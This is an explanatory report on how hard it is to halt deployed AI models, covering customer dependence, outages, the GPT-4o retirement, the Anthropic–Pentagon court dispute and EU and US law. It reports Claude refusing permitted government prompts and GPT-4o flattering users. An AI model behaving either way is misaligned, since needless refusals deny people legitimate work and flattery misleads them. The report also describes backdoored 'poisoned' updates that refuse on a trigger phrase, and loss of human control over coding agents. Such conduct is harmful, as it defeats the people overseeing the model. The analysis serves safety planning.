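Some forms of dependence take much longer to undo than others. A customer might adapt its prompts to another model in a week, but it could need six months to hire and train replacements for the staff it let go. Cutting staff also shifts the burden of a shutdown onto others. A hospital that replaces its typists with a model saves on wages, but if the model stops, its patients wait longer for their discharge letters.

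A single firm can't easily see how many others depend on the same model. Shelby cites a survey from November 2024 in which around three quarters of British financial firms already used AI, with large general-purpose models accounting for about a sixth of the uses. These figures don't show how many firms would be in trouble at once if one provider halted a model.

### What Italian programmers lost in 2023

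On 1 April 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks over privacy concerns. ChatGPT was far less capable than today's models, but the ban is some of the best evidence about a long halt, because a whole country lost access at once and economists could compare Italy with its neighbours.

Kreitmeir and Raschky reported in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) that Italian programmers who belonged to an organisation were about half as likely as usual to release new software in the first two working days after Italy's ChatGPT ban. Releases then returned to normal. But releases are rare events, and the programmers' total activity did not change significantly.

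The same economists replaced this study with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024). It covered more than 36,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. It compared four working days after the ban began with the same four days a week earlier, and found no significant effect on overall output. Less experienced Italians were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two days, and project owners accepted more of their code. This may be because ChatGPT had been giving novices faulty code that took them a long time to fix.

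Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, found the opposite for novices. They followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the ban until four weeks after it. Losing ChatGPT reduced Italians' output by 6.4% on average, and by about 15% among the quarter of users with the newest accounts. Those novices still produced 8.5% less in the four weeks after access returned, though the evidence for this is weaker. More experienced users had no significant loss of output.

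Bonabi and colleagues argue that four days is too short to capture how software projects develop, but they got similar results from the first week of the ban alone. The short period therefore can't fully explain the difference between the studies. The two teams also chose different comparison countries and defined novices differently. Kreitmeir and Raschky mainly recorded whether a user produced anything on a given day, while Bonabi and colleagues counted how much. The effect on novices remains uncertain, but neither of the larger studies suggests that Italian programming came close to stopping.

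The ban was also easy to get around. Searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location, jumped within days, and GitHub's Copilot remained available. A VPN doesn't help if a provider withdraws a model worldwide.

Programmers now rely on AI much more than they used to. In an experiment that began in August 2025, METR (2026) paid 57 programmers $50 an hour to work on tasks they chose themselves, and randomly decided which tasks they could use AI for. In a survey, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One programmer never finished any of the tasks that had to be done without it.

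In a METR experiment, AI reduced the time tasks took by an estimated 18% for programmers who had taken part in an earlier METR study and 4% for newcomers, though both estimates are compatible with no effect. METR thinks the true benefit is probably larger, because the experiment missed the people and tasks that gain the most from AI. That would also make the experiment a poor guide to how much a halt would disrupt work, since during a halt programmers couldn't hold back the tasks they dread doing without AI, as they could in the experiment.

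### Outages and longer halts

Accidental outages provide more frequent evidence. After a brief Claude outage on 24 February 2026, a start-up founder claimed that productivity in Silicon Valley had fallen by 90%, according to NDTV's *Brief Claude AI Outage Led To "90% Productivity Drop In Silicon Valley"*. Researchers who have measured the impact of outages report much smaller effects.

Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, studied eight ChatGPT outages during American stock-market hours in 2023, which lasted about two hours on average. Trading volume fell by roughly 10%, but only after about 30 minutes, according to Chong, in *Generative AI and the stock market*. Because of this delay, investors were probably using ChatGPT to digest information rather than to place orders. The fall was larger for companies with fresh news. In a separate study, small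 investors' trades normally tracked an AI-based measure of sentiment but stopped doing so during outages (WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025)).

Wu (2026) presents newer data in *AIDA*. The registry includes 709 disruptions to 17 AI companies' services that affected software developers and lasted between one and 24 hours. Wu compared disruptions at OpenAI and Anthropic with records from Ethereum, a public blockchain on which automated programs compete for profitable trades. On the day of an eight-hour disruption, the number of operators releasing a new trading program fell by a third. It was down by a third again two days later and seemed to rebound on the third day. Over all four days, releases were about 15% lower. Programs already in service kept trading as usual.

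How much a short halt disrupts a customer depends heavily on how they use the model. A service that sends requests to the model while running, such as a bank's support assistant, fails within seconds. If programmers only use the model to write software, a halt delays the next version.

Outages are a poor guide to a halt of several weeks, because people can postpone work for a day. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which ten frequent users in South Korea, most of them students, kept diaries while they went without language models for four working days. Some put tasks off until the study was over, and others rearranged their schedules or accepted lower-quality work, which a business can't do for long.

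Suppose a tax firm receives 200 returns a day. It can complete 200 a day with a model and 120 without it, and overtime adds 20 a day in either case. After a one-day halt, the firm is 60 returns behind and takes three days to catch up. After a halt of 20 working days, it is 1,200 behind and takes another 60 days to catch up. But if it can switch to an equally good model after five days, the backlog peaks at 300 and is gone by day 20. Studying only the one-day halt would not reveal how quickly the firm could switch, which determines whether 1,200 clients or none are still waiting on day 20.

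Short outages also reveal little about lost skill. Wu cites research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues in which customer-support agents who had used an AI assistant for several months kept their faster pace when it went down, apparently because they had learned from it. But all ten participants in Oh and colleagues' study thought language models had held back their skills. One described himself as a developer who couldn't even catch a bug. *When ChatGPT Is Down, So Are Our Brains* (Xu, Velez and colleagues, 2026) also suggests that people's judgement may suffer after they lose access.

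These findings may be compatible, because a support agent can remember good answers to common questions, while a programmer who pastes in code without understanding it learns little. Some diary-keepers also benefited from the break. They understood their own work better, and two found other people more helpful than the model.

### The retirement of GPT-4o

Personal attachment is harder to measure than output, but it has already led a provider to restore a model it had withdrawn. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Some of the users who protested complained about performance or price, while others had lost what they regarded as a friend. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan et al., 2026) cites an analysis of the #Keep4o campaign that found both practical dependence on the model and a feeling that it was irreplaceable.

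Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users. In late January 2026 it announced that it would permanently retire the model from ChatGPT, which it did on 13 February. OpenAI said only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, but because ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, that could be several hundred thousand people.

OpenAI reversed its first removal of GPT-4o even though everyone had access to a newer model. A tax firm can use any model that reads invoices correctly, but a more capable model may not replace GPT-4o for someone who thinks of it as a friend.

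GPT-4o's appeal was part of the concern about it. OpenAI had already rolled back one version for excessive flattery. If a model makes some users dependent by agreeing with everything they say, those users will probably object most to losing it, so their protests are poor evidence that the model is good for them. A provider that treats popularity as a reason to keep such a model running could protect the behaviour it should stop.

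Still, losing the model can harm users. Do and colleagues compiled 30 cases between February 2023 and May 2026 in which a company changed or ended an AI companion. The most common reason was safety or regulation, which played a part in 15 cases. For 19 of the cases, the researchers analysed 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments from 90 days before the change to 14 days after it. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts rose immediately after the change. Several of these increases tended to be larger when users lost the features that sustained the relationship, or when the company gave them little help with the transition.

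Reddit posts can't establish a diagnosis, and the people who write them may be unusually attached to their companions. Apart from cases where users lost a companion entirely, the researchers included only changes that users had reacted badly to, so the results don't describe a typical update. The results are a good reason for a provider to plan for users' distress before it withdraws a companion, but they don't justify leaving a dangerous one running.

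Advance notice seems to help. Do and colleagues cite an experiment in which warning people before an AI interaction ended reduced their feelings of loss, especially among those who were strongly attached. In October 2025, the companion app Character.AI announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended chats by late November, and it began by limiting them to two hours a day.

A month's notice is reasonable if the harm builds up slowly, but not if a chatbot is encouraging people to hurt themselves. In that case, the provider should block the dangerous conversations at once, let users save their old ones and direct them to human help. OpenAI has tried a similar partial restriction, routing some sensitive ChatGPT conversations to other models. Some users complained that this interrupted established conversations, but they kept the rest of the service.

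OpenAI's decision to restore GPT-4o is a poor test of whether it would stand by a safety halt. The company had removed the model as part of a product launch, so bringing it back caused only embarrassment. If OpenAI had said the model was dangerous, it would have struggled to explain why paying users could have it. The final retirement was easier because most people had stopped using the model by then, but a provider with an urgent safety problem can't wait six months for that to happen.

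### When the repair needs the model

A provider may need a model to find out what that model has done. Anthropic, for example, used Claude to review transcripts when it searched for more break-ins in 2026. If it had halted every Claude model first, it would have needed another way to review the transcripts. If the misbehaving model is the only reviewer available, its findings are hard to trust.

Other dependencies are easier to overlook. Suppose a provider's engineers install every change to their servers with a coding agent that runs on the model they want to stop. Stopping the model also stops the agent, so they can't install the earlier version. A customer that uses the model to sort its alerts has a similar problem, because the halt disables the tool that would have notified staff of the halt.

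*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies methods from industries such as aviation to a typical AI developer that uses coding agents internally. It defines loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably limit, check, reverse or halt the changes AI makes, in time to prevent serious harm. By this definition, slow monitoring or staff gradually ceasing to check an agent's work carefully can be enough for a developer to lose control, even if the agent isn't resisting at all.

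One proposed rule would require a developer that has lost the ability to shut a model down to restore that ability before safety-relevant work continues. The developer might then have to stop work it considers urgent. But without the rule, staff could keep postponing the repair while the model made further changes that staff didn't understand. The rule also gives the developer a good reason to maintain tools that work without the model, such as installation scripts that people can run and logs they can search themselves.

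Carlucci and colleagues also searched developers' published safety frameworks and other public documents for the people responsible for these decisions. They found one role with the authority to expand an internal agent's deployment, but none with the authority to reduce it or to pause or restrict the agent. Companies may have assigned these powers privately, but outsiders can't check.

### Whether halting gets harder with time

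Microsoft and Meta withdrew Tay and Galactica within days of releasing them, and O'Brien and colleagues expected such withdrawals to become harder once other products depended on a model. If they are right, a developer can halt a model most easily just after release, when the developer knows least about how it behaves in real use. Halting it will have become harder by the time the developer has good evidence of a rare fault.

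The early withdrawals of Tay and Galactica are weak evidence for a trend, because both were experiments that embarrassed their owners, who might have withdrawn them just as quickly a year later. GPT-4o is a better example, because it had been available for 15 months when OpenAI first tried to remove it from ChatGPT. However, many people used Grok on X, and xAI still silenced it there in July 2025, though only for a few days.

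GPT-4o's final retirement suggests that dependence on a particular model can also decline. A model may be hardest to halt in the middle of its life, when customers have built on it but not yet moved to a successor. But halting all of a provider's models at once probably gets harder every year, because customers who leave one model usually move to another.

Switching between AI companies may be getting easier. When Claude was unreliable for a couple of days in March 2026, Rowe (2026) moved to Gemini each time and finished the work, though the switch was disruptive. One person's experience is weak evidence of how hard switching would be for a company with hundreds of prompts and automated tests. But switching would have been harder a few years ago, when fewer models were good enough to replace one another.

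Customers also have frequent practice dealing with disruptions. The number of days with severe disruption at major AI and cloud services rose from six in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla*. In Wu's data, at least one of the 17 AI companies had a disruption affecting developers in about 14% of hours. These disruptions have probably taught many customers to keep a second account, but not how to manage for three weeks without a model they rely on.

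When customers can easily switch to another provider, a halt harms them less but can cost the provider more. Suppose a provider earns $1 million a day from a model and halts it for one day. If 5% of its customers move to a competitor and stay there, it loses another $50,000 a day, and after 20 days these losses exceed the sales it lost during the halt. O'Brien and colleagues similarly warn that companies that withdraw models as a precaution may fall behind less careful rivals. Under the decision rule described earlier, easy switching may therefore make the provider more reluctant to halt, even though a halt would do less harm to society as a whole.

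### Second suppliers, drills and limits on critical use

A second supplier is most useful if the customer uses it year-round. The tax firm could send 20 of its 200 daily returns to another company's model. Staff would notice when the two models treated the same kind of expense differently, and they would keep the prompts for both up to date. Maintaining two sets of prompts would be a small burden compared with 1,200 late returns.

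The tax firm doesn't need to do this for every task. Shelby proposes that firms classify each use of AI by how critical it is and how easily they could replace the model. The tax firm could use almost any model to draft reminders to clients, but reading handwritten receipts is both essential and hard to move to another model, so the firm should start there.

Two suppliers may still fail together. In Wu's registry, 27% of the developer disruptions with a stated cause came from problems at an underlying cloud company, although companies rarely state a cause. In November 2025, a failure at the internet company Cloudflare disrupted ChatGPT and many other services. The firm should therefore ask which clouds and networks its two suppliers use. Unless several companies discover the same fault, a safety halt is less likely to stop both suppliers, because it normally affects one company's models.

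Drills can expose dependence that nobody has written down. Google has long run them on Chubby, an internal service that helps its other systems coordinate. If Chubby has exceeded its reliability target in a quarter, engineers deliberately take it down for a while so that teams whose software can't work without it find out early.

An AI provider could do the same with a model. It might start with customers who volunteer, announce the date and switch the model off for 30 minutes at a quiet time. That would fit within the monthly error budget of a 99.9% uptime commitment if nothing else failed. The provider would learn which customers' requests moved to another model and which failed. It should also check that its own staff can stop and restart the model without the model's help.

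Half an hour is too short to test staffing or skill. To test those, the tax firm could have five employees work without the model for two weeks each year and measure how many returns they complete and how many mistakes they make. If they complete 80% of last year's number, the firm has found a decline that no outage would have revealed, and it can train people before it needs them.

The most drastic remedy is to keep models out of services that can't tolerate a halt. For example, a provider could refuse to sell to emergency services that have no fallback. But it may have little power to enforce such a limit on a customer like the US military, which relies on Claude. A ban would also deny these services any benefit the model provides when no halt is needed.

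Suppose a hospital's model catches two dangerous prescriptions a week that the pharmacists would miss. If the hospital bans the model, it misses 104 a year. If it uses the model and loses it for three weeks, it misses six in that time. Even if the pharmacists had become so careless that they missed another ten a week, the total for those three weeks would be 36. The hospital should use the model and keep its pharmacists in practice, for instance by having them check some prescriptions before seeing the model's answer. A ban makes more sense when a sudden loss could kill people before anyone could take over, as with a model that controlled a ventilator.

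## Deployments the developer cannot switch off

A hospital that worries about suddenly losing access to its model can run its own copy on machines the developer can't reach. The US military had a similar arrangement for Claude, and in 2026 two federal courts considered whether Anthropic could still interfere with it.

### Who can still stop the model

| Deployment | Who can stop the model | How a fix arrives |
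|---|---|---|
| A cloud company runs the copies, as Amazon does on Bedrock | The cloud company, for everyone; a customer, for its own use | The developer supplies a new version and the cloud company installs it |
| The customer runs a licensed copy on its own machines | The customer | The developer supplies a new version and the customer chooses whether to install it |
| A classified or other isolated network | The customer, or the contractor that runs the system | The customer tests the new version, then someone carries it onto the network |
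| Anyone can download the weights | Each holder, for its own copy; a hosting company, for the copies it runs | The developer publishes a new version and each holder chooses whether to install it |

A developer cannot shut off its model on Amazon Bedrock itself, but this gives customers little protection, because Amazon cut off Fable 5 when Anthropic asked it to in June 2026. A cloud arrangement protects customers from a shutdown by the developer only if the cloud company would refuse such a request.

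A copy on the customer's own machines can be safer from a shutdown by the developer. However, the developer could include a licence check that contacts its servers every day and stops the model if it gets no reply. The developer could then switch the model off remotely, and an internet failure would also cause an outage. A customer can test for such a check by disconnecting the machine from the internet for a week.

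An isolated, or air-gapped, network has no connection to outside systems, so fixes arrive slowly. Suppose a developer discovers that its model misreads dates in medical records. The developer can repair its own service the next day, but an isolated hospital that tests every new version for three weeks must tolerate the fault or stop using the model until testing ends.

### The Pentagon's fear of a remote switch

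Claude was the first AI model on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*. The terms of use for the military prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not those two, arguing in part that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare.

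That argument is stronger when the developer can't halt the model. If Anthropic can't see what Claude does on a classified network or stop it when it misbehaves, a contract is one of the few ways it can keep Claude away from tasks where a mistake would kill people.

The dispute worsened after the January raid in which US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. A senior official told Axios that an Anthropic executive had asked Palantir, a software company that supplies the military, whether US forces had used Claude in the raid. The official took the question as a sign of disapproval. Anthropic denied discussing specific operations with the Pentagon, or with partners outside routine technical discussions. Under Secretary Emil Michael later wrote that the episode raised concerns that Anthropic might make its software stop working, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C.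 Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the new terms, or he would designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and on 3 March Hegseth formally designated it a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon argued in court that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if the company felt its red lines were being crossed. It called this an "unacceptable risk to national security", in a filing quoted in Engadget's *Defense Department says Anthropic poses 'unacceptable risk' to national security*.

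Anthropic responded that it can't manipulate Claude once the military has deployed it on classified networks (Gulf News, *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology*). Its head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, gave sworn evidence that the system is air-gapped and that Anthropic can't update it without the Pentagon's knowledge and action (*When the court said Orwellian*).

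Judge Rita Lin found this evidence unrebutted. Her ruling for the US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), explains that Anthropic can't access, alter or shut down a deployed model, or see the military's prompts. The model also doesn't change by itself. To update it, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which cloud companies and the Pentagon test before approving it for use.

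The government gradually abandoned its claim about a remote switch. On 17 March Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. At a hearing a week later, government lawyer Eric Hamilton didn't dispute that Anthropic could not do this, according to S&P Global. He also conceded that the government had no evidence that Anthropic could update Claude on Pentagon systems without consent. Lin asked why raising questions would make anyone suspect a company of planning a kill switch. In a new declaration that day, Michael discussed only the risk from updates, and the government's lawyers later wrote that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern". They warned instead that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" new version.

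A poisoned update is a more plausible danger than a remote switch. A developer could train a model to behave normally until it is given a certain phrase and then refuse to work, and tests with ordinary prompts would probably miss this. But as Lin pointed out, many defence suppliers could hide something in an update. The Pentagon also decides when to install a new model, and the government didn't claim to have found any sabotage in its audit of Anthropic's existing technology.

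A model can also refuse work because it was trained to, without any sabotage or remote switch. According to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), the court noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. In 2025, for instance, the ordinary commercial Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency and its suppliers to solve the problem. A fix that required a new model would take much longer on an isolated network, so the customer should test for unwanted refusals before relying on the model.

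### Six months to replace Claude

Trump gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase out Anthropic's products, and Hegseth said Anthropic would keep supplying the Pentagon for no more than six months. In early March the department's chief information officer ordered its staff to remove Claude within 180 days, which meant by the start of September. Before the split, the senior official had admitted to Axios that replacing Claude quickly would be hard because other companies were "just behind" in specialised government uses.

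Some civilian agencies needed far less time. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude immediately, and the Treasury removed Anthropic's models within about a week. Leaders at the Department of Homeland Security told staff to block Anthropic's tools with a firewall. None of these agencies needed Anthropic's help to stop using Claude. But agencies didn't necessarily know what they would lose. Three days after Trump's order, the health department told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives."

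The Pentagon was therefore calling Claude a national security risk while requiring Anthropic to keep supplying it. These positions can be consistent if the chance of sabotage is small and losing Claude overnight would endanger soldiers, since a gradual replacement is then the sensible choice. But a small chance is hard to reconcile with Michael's claim that interference was "reasonably likely". Lin also doubted that the fear was genuine, partly because Michael told Anthropic the day after the designation that they were "very close" to a deal.

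### Two courts, two answers

The government had designated Anthropic under two laws, and Lin set aside one of the designations on 27 August. She held that the law behind it covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, which doesn't describe a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. She also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it.

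On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The designation rests on a 2018 supply-chain law, which the majority read as covering manipulation by "any person", whatever the motive. The judges thought the lack of a kill switch didn't settle the matter, because Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training and the Pentagon can't use systems "trapped in amber".

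Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the majority opinion, had made a similar point at the May hearing. AI three months from now, he said, would be "totally different from the AI of today", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*. He was right that a customer with a frozen copy is secure only until it needs a better one. But withholding the next model doesn't interrupt work already running on the current one, so the customer has time to find another supplier. It wouldn't have that time if someone shut the model down during an operation.

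Anthropic's lawyer argued that a government that distrusts a model can stop buying it. In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), Anthropic accepts that the Pentagon may choose its contractors and negotiate its terms. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, answered that the Pentagon had to act quickly and faced a "very real prospect of new red lines". At the hearing, Judge Karen Henderson called the designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk "a spectacular overreach", and she dissented from the ruling that upheld it. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports her view that the 2018 law doesn't cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

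The D.C. Circuit's Anthropic ruling could make it riskier for a provider to keep a right to halt. The majority took "deny" in the 2018 law to mean "to decline to grant or allow", according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court. If a provider's contract lets it suspend a model that is deceiving people, that clause shows that the provider is able and willing to deny service, and on the majority's reading its good intentions don't matter. The case was about restrictions on use, so another court might treat a safety halt differently. Still, a company that wants military contracts now has a reason to leave such a clause out.

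On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse) lists the case as still open in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the upheld designation bars the military and its contractors from using Claude.

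### The customer's duty to detect and halt

Thayer (2026), who sides with the government in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a supplier of mission-critical AI creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses. Other customers may share the Pentagon's worry. A hospital, for example, could worry that its supplier might withdraw the model during an epidemic. Running the model on an isolated network removes most of this uncertainty, but then the hospital or the military has to notice misbehaviour and stop the model itself.

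The Pentagon is better prepared for this than most customers. It tests each new Claude model with prompts that imitate real work and compares the answers with those of people and other models. Once the model is running, a safeguard records a risk score for each prompt. Anthropic can't see the scores, and the safeguard can't intervene. Since it scores prompts, it is probably better at finding risky requests than false answers. If Claude misread an intelligence report while answering an ordinary question, someone at the Pentagon would have to notice the error.

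The Pentagon may not have enough expertise for this. In the memo that justified the designation, Michael warned that Claude could "drift" and get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. A deployed copy of Claude doesn't change, so that can't happen unless the Pentagon installs a new version. The Pentagon's engineers may well have known this even if the memo's author didn't. An unchanged model can still become less useful when the work changes, such as when an enemy starts using equipment the model has never seen. Staff looking for changes in the model might miss this.

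Customers that run their own copies also lose the benefit of a provider that can see problems across many customers. Suppose a fault makes a support assistant give false information in one conversation in 10,000, and one affected customer in ten complains. A bank with 5,000 conversations a day gets one complaint every 20 days and will probably treat it as a misunderstanding. A provider that serves 200 such banks could get ten similar complaints a day and spot the pattern within a week.

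Contracts could restore some of this shared knowledge. The terms in the Pentagon dispute limited what the military could do with Claude, but a ban on autonomous weapons doesn't tell anyone when to stop a model that misreads reports. For a customer that runs its own copy, useful terms might be:

- The customer always has someone on duty who can stop the model, and practises stopping it.
- The customer keeps records of the model's answers and reports serious faults to the developer within a day.
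- The developer warns all customers when it learns of a serious fault.
- The customer installs an urgent fix within an agreed time or stops using the affected function.

Reporting faults is hardest in classified work, because the military may not be able to share the prompt that exposed a fault. Its staff could try to reproduce the fault with invented data and send the developer that example. The military might also reject a deadline for installing fixes, since a rushed update could introduce the kind of hidden behaviour it fears. It could instead agree to disable the affected function until it finished testing the fix.

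### Models anyone can download

Downloadable models give customers similar independence without a negotiated contract. Many are released under open-source licences such as MIT or Apache 2.0, which provide the software "as is" and don't require anyone to monitor it or install fixes. A company can use such a model for years without the developer knowing.

Many American companies now use Chinese open-weight models, according to a report of 20 November 2026 by the Republican chairs of two House committees. The Record covered the report in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (November 2026). Users include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. Companies choose these models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. The chairs call the trend a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They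 want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models.

A Chinese developer can't switch off a copy of its model that an American company runs on its own machines, so the main security worry is what the developer might have trained into it. The Pentagon's lawyers had the same worry about a new version of Claude. Running the Chinese model in-house and restricting its connections can stop it from sending data abroad, but doesn't remove a hidden flaw from the weights.

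The warning that removal would take years is plausible for the economy as a whole, though it comes from politicians who want to restrict the models. The Pentagon allowed 180 days to remove one supplier's products from systems it controls, whereas nobody has a complete list of the companies that have downloaded a given model. Some of those companies have trained their own versions or built the model into products they sell. A single company could be much quicker, and one that uses the model only to sort emails might replace it in a week.

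These difficulties also make a recall nearly impossible. If a developer finds that its downloadable model gives dangerous medical advice, it can delete the download page, publish a warning and offer a repaired version, but the old copies keep running. Suppose 10,000 companies use the model, and every two weeks half of those still running the old version replace it. After eight weeks, 625 companies still have the dangerous version. Companies that trained their own versions would have to repeat their training and tests before switching to the repaired one.

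A company worried about losing access benefits from using a model that nobody can recall. In June 2026 every customer lost Fable 5 because of a single letter to Anthropic, but a letter to one developer could not remove a model already running on thousands of companies' machines. A downloaded copy also keeps working if the developer goes bankrupt, raises its prices or retires the model. The government could still forbid companies to use the model, as the House chairs propose for federal contract work, but it would have to enforce the ban company by company.

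This protection applies only to copies the company controls. If the company uses a downloadable model through a hosting service, the host can cut off its access. The company could move to another host or run the model itself, but only if it can get enough chips.

A bank could combine the two arrangements, using a provider's model for most customer support and a downloaded model on its own servers for lost and stolen cards. It could test the downloaded model thoroughly on that narrow task. Customers could then still block their cards if the provider halted its model. If the downloaded model started to misbehave, the bank could switch it off without asking anyone and send those customers to the night desk.

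## Laws that require a way to stop and laws that require continuity

A bank that runs its own model can switch it off at any time. From December 2027, EU law will sometimes require the bank to do so, while other laws already require it to keep important services running.

### The EU's duties to stop

The strictest rules in the EU's AI Act cover "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in hiring, education, critical infrastructure and credit assessment, such as a system that helps decide who gets a loan. A support assistant is probably not high-risk.

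Under the Act, the "provider" of a system is whoever develops it and puts it into use under their own name, and the "deployer" is whoever uses it professionally. A bank that builds a loan system on a rented Claude model is therefore both, while Anthropic is the provider of the model itself. "Withdrawal" means only stopping further supply of a system, and "recall" means taking it away from people who already use it.

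| Article | Who it concerns | What it provides | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | The system's provider | People overseeing the system must be able to interrupt it | 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit assessment; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |
| 20 | The system's provider | It must correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that breaks the rules | Same dates |
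| 26 | The deployer | It must suspend a system that may endanger people | Same dates |
| 93 | The European Commission | It may request the restriction, withdrawal or recall of a general-purpose model | 2 August 2026 |

The European Commission's *Article 14*, the current text of the first rule, calls for a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings the system to a halt "in a safe state". For the bank's agents that move standing orders, a safe state would leave no customer without an order. The article is a design requirement that gives the bank's staff a way to stop their own system. It doesn't specify when they should use it, and it doesn't give the model's developer a new way to stop the system.

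The European Commission's *Article 20* requires a system's provider to act "immediately" once it has reason to think the system breaks the Act's rules, so the provider can't wait for proof. Deployers have the clearest duty to halt. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a deployer to suspend a high-risk system and promptly tell the supplier and the authorities if it has reason to think the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. A loan system that marks down applicants from one ethnic group would qualify, while one that only loses the bank money probably wouldn't. The article has no exception for services that people depend on.

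These three articles cover complete systems, not the general-purpose models inside them. For models, the European Commission's *Article 93* lets it "request" a restriction, withdrawal or recall where "necessary and appropriate". A provider that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. The Commission's AI Office can hold talks with the provider first. If the provider offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case. Customers would then get more warning than they did from the US order of June 2026. The article doesn't mention customers, though the Commission could presumably consider them when deciding what is "appropriate".

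The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus, changed the dates. It came into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The National Law Review confirms that credit assessment is among the postponed uses, and *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* has the full timetable. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the burden on companies to late technical standards and late preparations by national authorities. The Act therefore doesn't oblige a European bank to have a stop button for its loan system until December 2027.

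The Omnibus also added a ban that took effect on 2 December 2026. Companies may not supply AI that is meant to produce intimate images of people without their consent, or that foreseeably produces such images and lacks reasonable safeguards. Under the regulation's preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the misuse or sufficiently reduce it. xAI's restrictions on Grok in January would now have to meet this test. A provider can therefore comply by restricting a model without withdrawing it.

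### The code of practice for advanced models

Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks. They can show they do this by following the safety chapter of a voluntary code. The European Commission describes this chapter as relevant to only a small number of companies.

Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), signatories define in advance how much risk is acceptable and add a safety margin. If a model's risk is too high, or soon will be, they restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary", then add safeguards and repeat the whole assessment before continuing. To find problems after release, they can collect complaints, accept anonymous reports and pay people who find faults. They also give outside evaluators free access to the model, normally including a version with the fewest safeguards.

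*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) lists the four risks that the code singles out: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, sophisticated cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. An assistant that falsely tells people their cards are blocked would probably not qualify as any of these. The code's measure on withdrawal also contains nothing about warning customers or keeping an older version available, so a signatory could follow it fully and still suddenly leave a hospital without a model.

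### California and New York

A California bill, SB 1047, came closest to putting both concerns into one AI law. It would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to build a way to "promptly enact a full shutdown" of the model and of any versions it controlled. When shutting a model down, the developer would have had to consider, "as appropriate", the risk of "disruptions to critical infrastructure".

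The two requirements applied at different moments. The developer had to build the switch in every case, even if hospitals relied on the model. The developer would weigh the disruption only when deciding whether and how to use the switch. The bill also required a written safety protocol describing the conditions for a shutdown, so the developer would have had to think about them before an emergency. But the phrase "as appropriate" didn't specify how much weight to give hospitals. A developer could have delayed a shutdown for a day to let them prepare, or decided that the danger was too great to wait.

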